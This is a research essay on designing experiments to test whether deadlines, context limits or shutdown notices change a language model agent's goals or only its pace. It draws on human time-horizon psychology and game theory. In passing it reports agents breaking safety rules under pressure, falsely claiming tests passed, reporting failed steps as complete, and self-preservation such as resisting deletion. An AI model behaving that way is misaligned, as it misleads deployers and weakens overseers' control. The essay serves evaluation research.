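# Testing whether perceived remaining time changes the goals that language model agents pursue

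## What is being tested, and what would count as a change of goals

Language model agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, such as writing software or searching the web, with little human direction. The people who run them usually impose limits, such as a deadline or a cap on how much text the agent may process, and sometimes tell the agent that they will soon switch it off or replace it. The question is whether such a limit or notice changes only how the agent works or also what it works towards. This question has a precedent in psychology, in Laura Carstensen's theory that people who think they have little time left explore less and turn to what is emotionally meaningful now.

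Suppose a coding agent is fixing a bug in billing software. When its instructions set no time limit, it runs the project's tests before submitting a change. This time its operator tells it that 20 minutes are left, and it submits the change without running the tests.

An agent that skips tests near a deadline may now put less weight on correct code relative to submitting something, which would be a change of goal. It may instead have the same goal as before but be working faster and less thoroughly, with the tests among several steps it dropped, which is a change of pace. If the tests take 25 minutes and could not have finished before the deadline, skipping them is a sensible choice of means. If the operator's instructions required tests before every submission, the agent broke a rule, regardless of which explanation is correct.

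Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) observed a real agent close to this situation in *OWE-Bench*, a set of 26 long engineering tasks. They read 720 records of Claude Opus 5.5 working on five of the tasks. On four of the five, the model stopped once too little time remained for another change and a complete check. In one run, with about 23 minutes left, it wrote that there was "not enough time for another change plus a full validation run". Skipping a change it could not check is close to the opposite of submitting unchecked work, and it fits an undiminished concern for correctness, even though a count of test runs would be one lower.

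*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) hypothesizes that urgency and scarce resources lead even benign agents to rank finishing the task above safety rules. *PropensityBench* (2025) uses a deadline scale with 11 levels, running from no relevant deadline, through "minutes remaining", to a deadline that has already passed. Breaking a safety rule at the high levels is a problem for whoever deployed the agent, but it does not establish that the agent's goals changed. The agent may always have ranked the task above the rule, but had no need to break the rule while there was time to finish the task and follow it.

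The agent may also have skipped the tests for reasons unrelated to time. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build on their own earlier code, only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time budget, and agents cited the budget as a reason for stopping in 3%. In 52%, they reported the step as complete and named no failing check. The 20-minute case is therefore weak evidence until someone runs the same agent on the same bug several times without the warning.

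### The agent and its clock

A language model continues text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The instructions and request that people write for it are the prompt. By itself, the model can only produce text. It becomes an agent when a harness, the software around it, supplies tools, instructions and limits. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a loop in which the harness calls the model, carries out any tool calls in its output (such as running a command), adds the results to the text and calls the model again.

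Testing an agent therefore means testing a model and a harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states. The harness can matter a good deal when the test involves time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for a set duration. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended 61% of its runs within 5% of the requested time in the Codex harness and 27% in Claude Code.

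An episode is one complete run of an agent on one scenario (Anthropic calls this a "trial"). A single episode is weak evidence because a model's output varies from run to run. Each episode produces a transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, and an outcome, which is the final state of the files or database. The agent's own statements in the transcript can be false. For example, it can write that the tests passed when it never ran them.

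The context window is the maximum amount of text, in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives sizes of 200,000 to one million tokens for the company's models. The model's own output counts towards the total, so an agent fills its window as it works.

A language model has no internal clock, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko put it, and can only infer time from its context. It does not run between calls. When new text arrives, the model can estimate elapsed time only from explicit time markers and the amount of text, according to *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang and colleagues, 2025). The amount of text can mislead badly, since a user may paste ten pages in a second or spend five minutes typing a sentence.

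Agents do use such clues. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), a user resumes a conversation after a break. Four reasoning models called a clock tool in 157 of 168 replies when the message omitted the date, but in only 30 of 168 when it included a timestamp. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished run had taken, then asked again after removing timestamps and other time cues from the record. GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38. Most of that increase came from short quiz questions. Without them, the error was a factor of 1.7, so the model could still roughly estimate the duration of longer work from the remaining record.

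General knowledge about durations is not much of a substitute for knowing one's own running time, a distinction drawn in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026). On 11 test pairs where labels of a task's complexity pointed to the wrong answer, GPT-5 got two right. The sample is tiny, but this is worse than guessing, which suggests that the model was relying on the labels.

### Stated limits, binding limits and the perceived horizon

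An experimenter cannot directly set an agent's sense of remaining time. Three quantities need to be distinguished. The stated limit is the one the agent is told about, whether or not anyone enforces it. A binding limit stops the run or makes an option impossible. The perceived horizon is how much time, or how many steps or tokens, the agent believes it has left.

In ordinary use, the stated limit can differ from the one that binds. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory token allowance with a countdown visible to the model, so the stated limit may not bind. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did roughly the reverse. They requested a duration but enforced a hidden cutoff at twice the longest duration for that task.

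The perceived horizon can differ even when the other two are identical. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal et al., 2026) gave negotiating agents the same total time but told only some of them how many seconds remained at every turn. The others had to keep track themselves. An agent that tracked time well should gain little from the updates. Because frequent updates might help merely by reminding agents of the deadline, the study added a condition that repeated the original total at each turn without giving the time remaining.

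Binding limits mostly make it harder to test an agent's goals. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) reports that short enforced time budgets often cut coding agents off before they could finish writing, validating and repairing test code. This is useful for setting budgets, but an agent that was cut off before validation has not shown how much it valued validation. A cleaner design varies the stated limit and sets every binding limit high enough that the agent never reaches it.

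### Where a short horizon comes from

An agent can be short of time because its task has a deadline, its context or number of steps is limited, or someone is about to shut it down. These situations differ in what stops, whether any memory survives, and whether anyone continues the work.

After a deadline, an agent can no longer improve the work that was due, but it keeps its history and may start another task a minute later.

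An agent that reaches its context limit can no longer keep everything it has read and done in its window. What happens next depends on the harness. In a post on harnesses for long-running work, Anthropic distinguishes compaction, in which the same agent continues from a summarised history, from a reset, in which a fresh agent starts with an empty window and a handoff note. Without such a note, a new session "begins with no memory of what came before", according to Anthropic, as quoted by VentureBeat. Some harnesses also store a full log outside the window, and the agent can reread parts of it later. A cap on steps works in a similar way, except that the run can stop with most of the window still empty.

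The end of the agent itself can mean several events. In *SurvAIval*, a benchmark for self-preservation, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) include shutdown, replacement, restriction and retraining. They point out that a request to accept shutdown can mean a short pause or permanent deletion. The agent's work may stop with it or pass to a successor.

| Source | What ends | What memory survives | Who can continue the work |
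|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline on the task | The chance to improve this result | All of it | Usually nobody; the agent can take up other tasks |
| Limit on context or steps | The current window or run | A summary, a handoff note, a stored log, or nothing | The same agent after compaction, or a fresh one |
| Shutdown or replacement | The agent's operation, for a while or for good | Everything after a pause, perhaps nothing after deletion | The resumed agent, a successor, or nobody |

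A careless prompt easily mixes up a task deadline with the end of the agent. "We are shutting you down in 20 minutes" announces both, so if the agent then fixes a bug without running the tests, we can't tell which one caused the omission. Separating them requires one condition in which the agent keeps working after the deadline, and another in which the agent is shut down but a competent successor finishes the job. Zhang and colleagues draw a related distinction when scoring their episodes, between agents that protect themselves and agents that protect their task. An agent that resists deletion because nobody else will complete the repair may have no goal beyond the repair.

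### Goals as trade-offs

According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), cognitive science and computer science both treat goals as states that combine with knowledge of the world to organise purposeful behaviour. Knowing how much time is left is part of that knowledge, so an agent that learns 20 minutes remain can act quite differently without changing its goal.

For testing purposes, a goal is best defined by the trade-offs an agent makes among outcomes. Suppose C measures how correct the delivered code is, F measures how many requested features it contains, and the agent's choices fit a value of V = aC + bF. The ratio a/b is the number of features the agent would give up for one more unit of correctness. A goal shift is a change in how much the agent values different outcomes, which in this example is a change in a/b. A deadline also puts some combinations of C and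 F out of reach, so an agent with a fixed a/b will choose differently from those that remain, and that difference does not count as a goal shift.

To detect a change of goals, it helps to offer choices that the deadline does not affect. For example, an agent might choose between repairing a known fault and adding a feature, where either job takes a minute and delivers its full benefit before time runs out. If the agent picks the repair when it has all day and the feature when it has 20 minutes, a shortage of time cannot explain the switch. This assumes that the agent did not also infer from the time warning that the operator now prefers features, which is hard to rule out.

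Pacing is a change in how fast, how long or how thoroughly the agent works towards the same goal. One OWE-Bench task is to design an aircraft using twelve simulated test flights. Claude Opus 5.5 made its twelfth flight a median of 79 minutes into the run when its instructions gave it eight hours, and 51 minutes in when they gave it four. These figures don't suggest that its goal for the design changed.

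We also need to check whether the dropped activity was a goal in the first place. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed an agent in grid worlds where it had to fetch a key to get through a locked door. The agent handled this well, but when the door was removed and the key was left, the useless key still influenced its route. The coding agent may similarly run tests as a means to correct code, or out of a habit that persists even when it serves no purpose. Dropping the tests would mean something different in each case, but neither would show that the agent had dropped the goal of writing correct code.

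The definition faces two objections. The first is that behaviour does not fix goals uniquely, because each act also reflects beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point and adds that we can at least guess animals' drives, whereas both the goals and the beliefs of language models are uncertain. An agent that skips a ten-minute test because it wrongly thinks two minutes remain behaves just like one that has stopped caring about tests. Measuring the perceived horizon separately leaves the goals as the only unknown. The second objection is that an agent may have no stable trade-offs to begin with. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) examines whether models' choices are consistent enough to count as preferences at all; a model that picks A over B, B over C and C over A has no exchange rate between them. If an agent's choices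 are already circular with unlimited time, we cannot say that a deadline shifted its trade-offs.

Testing for a change of goals does not require a view on whether agents experience anything. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) takes what it calls a functional perspective, relying on a model's behaviour and setting aside inner experience. Zhang and colleagues likewise define self-preservation by what an agent does, make no claim about intent, and treat the reasons it gives as separate information. A goal shift defined by behaviour would not show that an agent facing shutdown dreads being switched off.

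### Why the limit in a test matters

Cole and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 on the aircraft task with a stated limit of either four or eight hours. It scored 14.3 points higher with the eight-hour limit, on a scale where 100 is roughly the best attainable result. No run reached its limit, and 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours, so the difference came from the stated limit. Another model, GLM-5.3, worked about as long with a sixteen-hour limit as with an eight-hour one (1.61 hours against 1.57) and scored about the same. The researchers conclude that scores at one limit need not carry over to another.

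Their finding concerns pace and performance. It is less well established whether priorities also fail to carry over. The practical worry is that a company might evaluate its coding agent with a whole day per task, find that it always runs the tests, and then deploy it on jobs with a 20-minute limit, where it skips them. If the agent skips the tests because they do not fit in the time, faster tests or a longer limit will solve the problem. If it is breaking a rule, the harness can refuse any submission that has not passed the tests. A goal shift would be harder to repair, because the agent would choose differently even when it had time for everything, and a check on the tests would catch only that one symptom.

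## What psychology found about people who think their time is short

The psychologist Laura Carstensen proposed in the early 1990s that people's sense of how long they have left to live strongly affects what they want. According to her socioemotional selectivity theory, people who expect a short future choose to concentrate on the relationships that mean most to them. This was an alternative explanation for why older people tend to have fewer social contacts than younger people, which many researchers had attributed to mental and physical decline.

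Carstensen, Isaacowitz and Charles (1999), in *Taking time seriously*, divide social motives into acquiring knowledge and regulating emotion. People favour acquiring knowledge when their time seems open-ended and regulating emotion when it seems limited. For example, an awkward dinner with a stranger from another profession may turn out to be useful for years, which matters less to someone who expects to have little time left. Dinner with an old friend is still worth having then, because its value doesn't depend on what happens later.

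Age matters in this theory only because older people usually have less time left. Unlike an explanation based on decline, the theory therefore predicts that young people who expect an ending should choose company the way older people do, that older people who expect extra years should choose the way young people do, and that both changes should reverse if the expectation does. It also predicts a gradual change over a lifetime. *Future Time Perspective*, a commentary on a set of 2018 articles about perceived time, reports that people's social networks narrow most steeply in their 30s and 40s, which is too early for the losses of old age to be the cause.

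Carstensen and her colleagues describe this as a change of goals, but it need not be a goal shift, meaning a change in how people trade one goal off against another. The benefits of knowledge come later, so a person with little time left gets less out of it. Someone who values learning and friendship as much as before would still see more of old friends as the end approached. Few of the human experiments can distinguish this from a real change in values.

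### Shortening and lengthening the future

Fredrickson and Carstensen (1990) asked people whether they would rather spend free time with an immediate family member, a recent acquaintance they seemed to have much in common with, or the author of a book they had read. The family member represents emotional closeness, and the other two represent exploration. According to the website Brewminate, 65% of the young people chose the acquaintance or the author, while 65% of the older people chose family. When young people imagined they would move across the country in a few weeks, 80% chose family, up from 35%.

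The move leaves all three choices available but changes how much each is worth. A recent acquaintance is unlikely to become a friend if you leave in three weeks, and you may not see your family again for months. A rise of 45 percentage points is very large, but it could have happened without any change in people's values. It is also based on what people said they would do in an imagined situation.

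Fung, Carstensen and Lutz (1999) tested the opposite change by asking older people to imagine that a medical advance would give them about 20 more years of healthy life. With this longer future in mind, their preferences resembled those of younger adults, as Jiang and Carstensen (2023) recount in *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*. This result adds a lot of support for the theory. A wish for comfort might explain why people who are upset about an approaching ending turn to their families, but it does not explain why good news about their lifespan would make older people more interested in strangers.

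Lang and Carstensen (2002) had 480 German adults, aged 20 to 90, sort cards that described goals by priority. People who saw their future as limited put emotionally meaningful goals first, while people who saw it as open-ended gave priority to knowledge and other practical aims. The researchers measured how people saw their future without trying to change it, so something else, such as health, could have influenced both that view and the ranking.

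*Future Time Perspective* describes an experiment in which Chu, Grühn and Holland (2018) asked people to write "bucket lists" of things to do before dying. When the researchers made life's limits prominent, participants of all ages listed more emotionally meaningful goals than knowledge-seeking ones. Goals about the participant's own identity made up a large share of the lists in every condition, and these fit neither class well. Carstensen's early version of the theory had a third class for the self-concept, but she later dropped it because her group could not separate it from emotional goals in the data. A test that offers only two kinds of option can easily hide a category like this.

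Real events can also make life seem short. Fung and Carstensen (2006) studied people's choices of social partners during the 2003 SARS epidemic in Hong Kong and shortly after the September 11 attacks in the United States. In both cases, younger people's preferences resembled those of older people. Jiang and Carstensen applied the idea to the COVID-19 pandemic, using preregistered hypotheses. They surveyed four separate samples of Americans, two near the first peak and two after vaccines arrived. Participants chose among the same three companions for a half-hour online chat.

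| Survey by Jiang and Carstensen | Participants | Chose family, age 18–35 | Chose family, age 36–59 | Chose family, age 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 254 | 66% | 71% | 77% |
| May 2020 | 577 | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| March 2021 | 527 | 58% | 71% | 73% |
| June 2021 | 490 | 51% | 63% | 71% |

The age groups did not differ significantly in either 2020 survey but did in both 2021 surveys. Jiang and Carstensen conclude that the pandemic moved young people towards older people's goals and that vaccines let them look to the long term again. The percentages move in the predicted direction, but the contrast in significance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gap between the youngest and oldest groups was 11 points in April 2020 and 15 points in March 2021, and the April sample was less than half the size of the March one, which makes a gap harder to detect.

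The pandemic also changed much besides perceived time, which the paper does not report measuring. The family option was "a member of your immediate family you have not recently seen", which in April 2020 may have described a relative whom the participant missed or worried about. In June 2021, 49% of fully vaccinated young adults chose family, compared with 57% of those who were not fully vaccinated. That fits the theory, but people decided for themselves whether to get the vaccine, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The shift among young adults was also small, at 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on which surveys one compares.

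### What the Future Time Perspective scale measures

Carstensen and Lang wrote a questionnaire in 1996, the Future Time Perspective scale, to measure how much future people think they have. People rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with statements such as "My future seems infinite to me" and "I could do anything I want in my future". A higher score means the person sees their future as more open.

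A person can have plenty of time left but few opportunities. A 25-year-old starting a long prison sentence, for example, has many years ahead but cannot spend them as she wants. Strough and colleagues (2016), in *Hour Glass Half Full or Half Empty?*, analysed answers from 3,933 American adults and found that two factors, future opportunities and limited time, fitted the data better than a single one. Until middle age, people focused more on their opportunities than on the limits of their time, but this reversed at around 60.

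In studies by Barber and Tan (2018), which *Future Time Perspective* summarises, changing older people's views of ageing altered how they rated their future opportunities but did not always alter how much time they thought they had. A researcher who looked only at the total score could mistake discouragement for a belief that less time is left. The same could happen with a coding agent. After a 20-minute warning, it may conclude that little time is left or that the bug is too hard to be worth attempting, and its answer to a vague question about its prospects would not show which.

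### Experiments in which a shorter future changed little

Much of the later research does not measure whom people choose to spend time with. Fung and Fung (2024), in *Emotionally Meaningful Goals in Late Adulthood*, reviewed studies published since 1992 and found that researchers most often measure "emotionally meaningful goals" as a preference for the positive over the negative. Another measure is a preference for close relationships. The two can conflict, as when someone visits a dying parent, which is meaningful and involves a close relationship but is unpleasant.

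Older adults tend to notice and remember pleasant things more, and unpleasant things less, than younger adults do. Psychologists call this the positivity effect. Barber and colleagues (2016) produced it in young adults with a short writing task. People who answered questions as though they had six healthy months left remembered relatively more positive and fewer negative pictures than those who answered as though they would live to 120.

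Mara Mather, a co-author of that study, later used the same writing task in three experiments on attention. In *About time?*, Kennedy and Mather (2026) had students watch 17 photographs, each for a tenth of a second, and report which way the one rotated landscape was turned. People miss the rotated picture more often when an emotional one appears shortly before it. If a short time horizon draws attention to positive things, pleasant pictures should cause relatively more misses than unpleasant ones. Earlier studies using this task had found that pattern in older adults compared with younger adults, so the task can detect a positivity effect.

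In the first experiment, 236 participants wrote about a short future, a long future or an unrelated topic. The topic made no significant difference to their attention, though a narrower analysis, limited to the two futures and the emotional pictures, came close to significance (p = 0.053). The second experiment had 431 participants and a preregistered plan, and the same analysis gave p = 0.556. The Bayes factor was 0.12, meaning the data were about eight times as likely under a model without the effect as under a model with it. In the third experiment, 259 students wrote about both futures in turn, and their attention again did not differ between the two.

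Such a result could mean that perceived time doesn't influence rapid attention, or that the writing task never changed perceived time. Distinguishing these explanations requires a manipulation check, which measures whether a treatment changed the belief it targeted. In the first experiment, participants rated their future an average of 4.82 out of 7 after writing about six months and 4.78 after writing about living to 120. In the second, the averages were 4.88 and 5.01. Neither difference was significant. Mood did change, rising by about 4 points on a 100-point scale after participants wrote about the long future and falling by about 3 after they wrote about the short one.

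The writing task therefore made students feel worse, but there was no sign that it made their future seem shorter. The check could have missed an effect that wore off, because students rated their future only after about 15 minutes of watching pictures. In the third experiment, students filled in the questionnaire before the writing task, so it could not measure the task's effect.

The third experiment also included a memory test like the one from 2016, with enough students to detect an effect as large as the one found then. The imagined future made no overall difference. Students who began with the short future recalled fewer positive than negative pictures after writing about it, the opposite of the prediction. Kennedy and Mather found this reversal only after they split the sample by task order, so it is weak evidence that the effect runs the other way. The failure to reproduce the 2016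 result is a bigger problem for the theory.

Kennedy and Mather offer several explanations. Some students who imagined living to 120 wrote that they would spend the extra years with loved ones, which is what people with a short future should want according to the theory. Young people may also feel mainly dread when they imagine dying in six months. In the third experiment, students were told to keep the writing topic in mind during the other tasks, whereas the 2016 study had presented the tasks as unrelated. Barber and Kim (2022) had already raised the more basic doubt that writing about one's last months prompts people to reflect on what matters to them, and that this reflection, rather than perceived time, may cause the positivity effect.

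None of this directly contradicts the experiments on choosing company, which measured a preference for closeness and gave people time to think. But limited time does not reliably change those choices either. *Time perspective and social preference in older and younger adults* (Segerstrom, Geiger and colleagues, 2016) reports two small studies, one of 101 young adults and one of 42 young and 39 older adults. Limited time increased the preference for close partners over knowledgeable ones only when participants had low self-regulatory fatigue (tiredness from exerting self-control).

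*Contrasting the Effects of Mortality Salience and Future Time Limitation* (2020) separated the effects of a short future from those of thinking about death, which most of these experiments mix together. The study randomly assigned 438 people to six conditions, including a limited future, a reminder of mortality, both, and neither. Participants then divided resources among recipients. Older adults gave more to people who were close to them and shared their cultural outlook when the condition involved limited time or reflection on death. The reminder of mortality had no effect. This supports the theory's focus on time, but younger adults' choices did not shift in any condition, even though their future normally seems the most open and so has the most room to shrink.

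### Well-being and the 2024 reply

The theory also suggests that older people report relatively good emotional well-being, despite the hardships of age, because they concentrate on what is emotionally meaningful. If so, people who see a limited future should feel better, or at least no worse. Chu and Carstensen (2022) acknowledge in *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory* that several studies found no such benefit, and that in some, seeing a limited future predicted poorer well-being.

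The survey by Strough and colleagues does not fit the theory well. People who focused on their limited time reported being more preoccupied with negative events. Older adults reported less preoccupation than younger adults, and this association became stronger when the analysis controlled for how people saw their future. If older people dwelt less on negative events because they sensed their time was limited, controlling for that sense should have made the association weaker.

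Carstensen and colleagues (2024) replied in *What's time got to do with it?* that existing questionnaires miss a central part of the theory, which is that people value their remaining time more as it runs out. They developed an Appreciation of Remaining Time scale to measure this. The distinction is reasonable, since a person can know that time is short and feel only dread. But appreciation is itself a favourable feeling, so a link between it and well-being would be less surprising than a link between well-being and the number of years someone expects to live. And if the older scale misses what matters, studies that used it to support the theory are also weaker evidence.

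The findings on well-being count more against the theory's account of emotion in old age than against its account of choice, because a short time horizon could change what people choose without making them happier. Comparing age groups is also a poor substitute for measuring perceived time. *The influence of age on emotion-regulatory strategies, emotional work demands*, a systematic review of workplace research, found only partial and indirect support for the theory, because researchers inferred changes in time horizon or goals from differences between younger and older workers.

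Age can change social behaviour without any awareness of a limited lifespan. *Within-individual changes reveal increasing social selectivity with age in rhesus macaques* reports that the animals concentrate on fewer and more important partners as they grow older, and suggests physical decline as one possible reason. However, *Social network shrinking is explained by active and passive effects* reports that wild macaques' networks shrink with age without the animals becoming more selective.

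### Lessons for a test on agents

Most of these experiments concern the end of a life or of a stay in one place. A task deadline is closer to ordinary hurry, which psychologists have studied separately. In an experiment by Darley and Batson (1973), seminary students on their way to lecture on the Good Samaritan were far less likely to help a man slumped in an alley when they were in a hurry. The hurried students may have valued helping just as much as the others, because stopping has worse consequences for someone who is late. Similarly, an agent that leaves a colleague's question unanswered near a deadline may value helping as much as it did before. Socioemotional selectivity theory is more relevant to a coming shutdown, although an agent has no obvious equivalent of a family member.

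An experimenter should both shorten and lengthen the time that agents think they have, as Fung, Carstensen and Lutz did with people, though lengthening is harder. In *Future Time Perspective in Occupational Teams*, workers imagined either losing their job to bankruptcy within a year or being allowed by a new law to postpone retirement by ten years. The extension had almost no effect on which teams they preferred, perhaps because ten extra years at the end of a career seemed remote. An agent that already assumes it has unlimited time will probably not react to an extension either, so the extension should be tested on an agent that believes time is short.

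For the coding agent, one group of episodes could begin with a 20-minute limit that the operator later extends to four hours, and another could begin with a four-hour limit that the operator later cuts to 20 minutes. The two notices should have the same wording apart from the numbers. If the agent's priorities depend on the time left, they should shift in opposite directions in the two groups. If any message about time disrupts the agent's behavior, both groups should change in the same way.

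The manipulation check should come straight after the notice and ask about the time left, not about the agent's prospects in general. Asking in separate episodes is safer, because the question may draw attention to time, as the instructions in Kennedy and Mather's third experiment may have done. Unlike students, agents can start each episode with an empty context window, so nothing carries over from a short-future episode to a long-future one.

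Reusing the human questions would be a mistake, because these studies are probably in a language model's training data and the model could choose the family member by repeating the published result.

Experimenters should also plan for a small effect or one in the opposite direction. Jiang and Carstensen calculated that 58 people per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point difference. By a similar calculation, detecting the 45-point increase reported in 1990 would take fewer than 20 per condition, but detecting the smallest pandemic difference, a rise from 58% to 65%, would take roughly 750. An experimenter who runs 20 episodes per condition, expecting agents to react as strongly as the students who imagined moving away, would most likely miss a 7-point effect.

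## What an agent with unchanged goals would do as time runs out

An agent with unchanged goals should still act differently when it has less time, because some options are no longer worth choosing. The fixed-goal baseline is the choice this agent would make with the time left. Suppose an agent tries something new in 80% of long episodes and 30% of short ones. We can't conclude anything about its goals from that 50-point drop until we know what drop the baseline predicts. The predicted drop could be anything from 0 to 100 points, depending on the task.

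### Trying an unknown option

Suppose an agent picks one of two options in each round and wants the highest possible total reward. The known option always gives a reward of 6. The unknown option gives either 10 every time (probability 0.4) or 2 every time (probability 0.6), and the agent learns which after one try.

The first try yields an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, which is 0.8 less than the known option. After that, the agent can keep the unknown option if it yields 10 and return to the known one if it yields 2, so each later round yields an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6. With H rounds left, staying with the known option yields 6H, and trying the unknown one first yields an average of 5.2 + 7.6(H − 1). On average, exploring therefore yields 0.8 less in the first round and 1.6 more in each later round.

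| Rounds left | Known option throughout | Unknown option first, 0.4 chance that it is good | Unknown option first, 0.1 chance that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 12 | 12.8 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 36 | 43.2 | 34.8 |
| 10 | 60 | 73.6 | 60.4 |

If the chance is 0.4, an agent with unchanged goals should explore in every six-round game and in no one-round game, so the baseline is a drop from 100% to 0%. Cutting the game from six rounds to two should make no difference, because exploring still has the higher expected value, 12.8 versus 12. An agent that explores with six rounds left but not with two has therefore departed from the baseline, although a few careless choices would not be surprising with so small a margin.

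The baseline also depends on what the agent believes. If it thinks the unknown option has only a 0.1 chance of being good, exploring is worthwhile only if at least ten rounds remain. So an agent that sticks with the known option in a six-round game may simply be pessimistic about the unknown one.

*Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks* (Averbeck, 2015) works out the same trade-off for slot machines that pay out with unknown probabilities, where an agent learns a little from each play. The calculation starts from the last choice, when learning has no further use, and works backwards. Trying an unfamiliar machine has extra value only if it might be better, enough plays remain to benefit from finding out, and the agent can switch back if it turns out worse. For example, if one machine has paid out on three of six plays and the agent expects an untried machine to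 pay out half the time, the two are equally good for a final play, but the untried one is better when many plays remain.

Psychologists have based a test on this logic, the Horizon Task. Participants see four plays of two slot machines and then make either one choice or six. According to Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, the best strategy is to add no bonus to the less familiar machine's average payout when one choice remains and a 3-point bonus when six remain. Among their 298 adult participants, both younger and older people gave the less familiar machine a larger bonus in the longer games, as the baseline predicts. Older adults gave it a smaller bonus than younger adults in both kinds of game. The number of choices left can't explain that difference, since it was the same for both age groups. *The effect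 of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* points out that comparing people's choices in longer games with their own choices in one-choice games controls for a general liking or dislike of uncertainty. The same comparison would be useful for language models. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) found that some models scored well on this task while hardly exploring.

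Running tests is also a way to get information. Suppose a coding agent's tests take 8 minutes, and fixing any bug they find takes another 10. With 20 minutes left, the agent can do both. With 15 minutes left, it can finish the tests but not a fix, so the tests are worth running only if a failure would lead it to hold back the change or warn the user. An agent that can do neither could skip the tests even if it cares about correct code as much as before.

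### Cooperating when the game may end

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. In a repeated game, defecting can lower a player's total score because the other player can retaliate in later rounds.

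Suppose the other player uses Grim Trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Let d be the chance that another round follows the current one. An agent that always cooperates can expect 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d). An agent that defects now and in every later round can expect 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, which simplifies to d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

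Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments with these payoffs in which each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last. Against Grim Trigger, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14 when that chance is 10%, 12 and 8 when it is 25%, and 4 and about 5.3 when it is 75%. An agent that cares only about its own score should therefore cooperate in the first two tournaments and defect in the third. Someone who saw only its moves might wrongly conclude that it had stopped caring about its partner.

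A chance of at least 0.5 makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both players expect the other to defect, neither gains by cooperating alone, however long the game lasts. The threshold also depends on the opponent. Tit for Tat copies the other player's previous move, so an agent can take 5 now and accept 0 in the next round to restore cooperation, instead of earning 3 in both. Cooperating is better only if 3 + 3d ≥ 5, which requires d to be at least two thirds. At d = 0.6, the same selfish agent should cooperate with Grim Trigger and defect against Tit for Tat.

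The calculation changes again if the players know which round is the last. In round ten of a ten-round game, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Cooperating in round nine then can't influence round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, runs back to round one. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives a formal proof for a similar game, in which one player can give up some of its own payoff to help another. A game with a 0.9 chance of continuing after each round also lasts ten rounds on average, but cooperation can survive in it. An agent with unchanged goals may therefore behave very differently when told that a game will last "about ten rounds" than when told that it will last exactly ten.

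Backward induction is a demanding assumption. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) notes that people typically still cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) analyses players who choose a single probability of following Grim Trigger for the whole game, so they can't plan to defect only in the last round. With the payoffs above, its condition for full cooperation is 2(H − 1) ≥ 4, which holds for any game of three or more rounds. In a ten-round game, the baseline is therefore constant defection if the agent uses backward induction and constant cooperation if it reasons like these players. Language models may not fit either baseline. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model cooperated more when the horizon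 was indefinite but did no backward induction.

Researchers can also apply the right theory to the wrong horizon. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) correct such a mistake from an earlier version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. Their games had the same payoffs and always stopped after 15 rounds, and they had judged the models against constant defection. But the prompt gave only the current round number and never mentioned an end, so cooperation rates of 89% to 95%, which persisted through round 15, were compatible with a rational response to an open-ended game. An experimenter has to calculate the baseline from the horizon the model perceives, even when the actual limit is different.

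### Rewards that arrive after the deadline

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. A patient agent with no deadline would normally take the larger sum. If the money has to arrive within one to five years, only the $20,000 counts, and an agent that switches to it has not become less patient. (A small model, Qwen3-4B, still chose the late payment about half the time, while several frontier models almost never did.)

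This reasoning applies only when the deadline ends the benefits of the work as well as the agent's activity. Suppose a coding agent could spend five minutes writing a guide that will save its user an hour next month. If the user is moving to other software tonight, the guide has lost its value. If the operator is instead going to switch the agent off in 20 minutes, the guide is worth just as much to the user. An agent working for the user's benefit should still write it, unless something more useful needs those minutes, but an agent that wanted the guide for its own later use should not. The baseline for behavior before a shutdown therefore depends on who the agent's work was meant to benefit. An experimenter needs to establish this in episodes without any threat of shutdown.

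### A formal definition of goal shift

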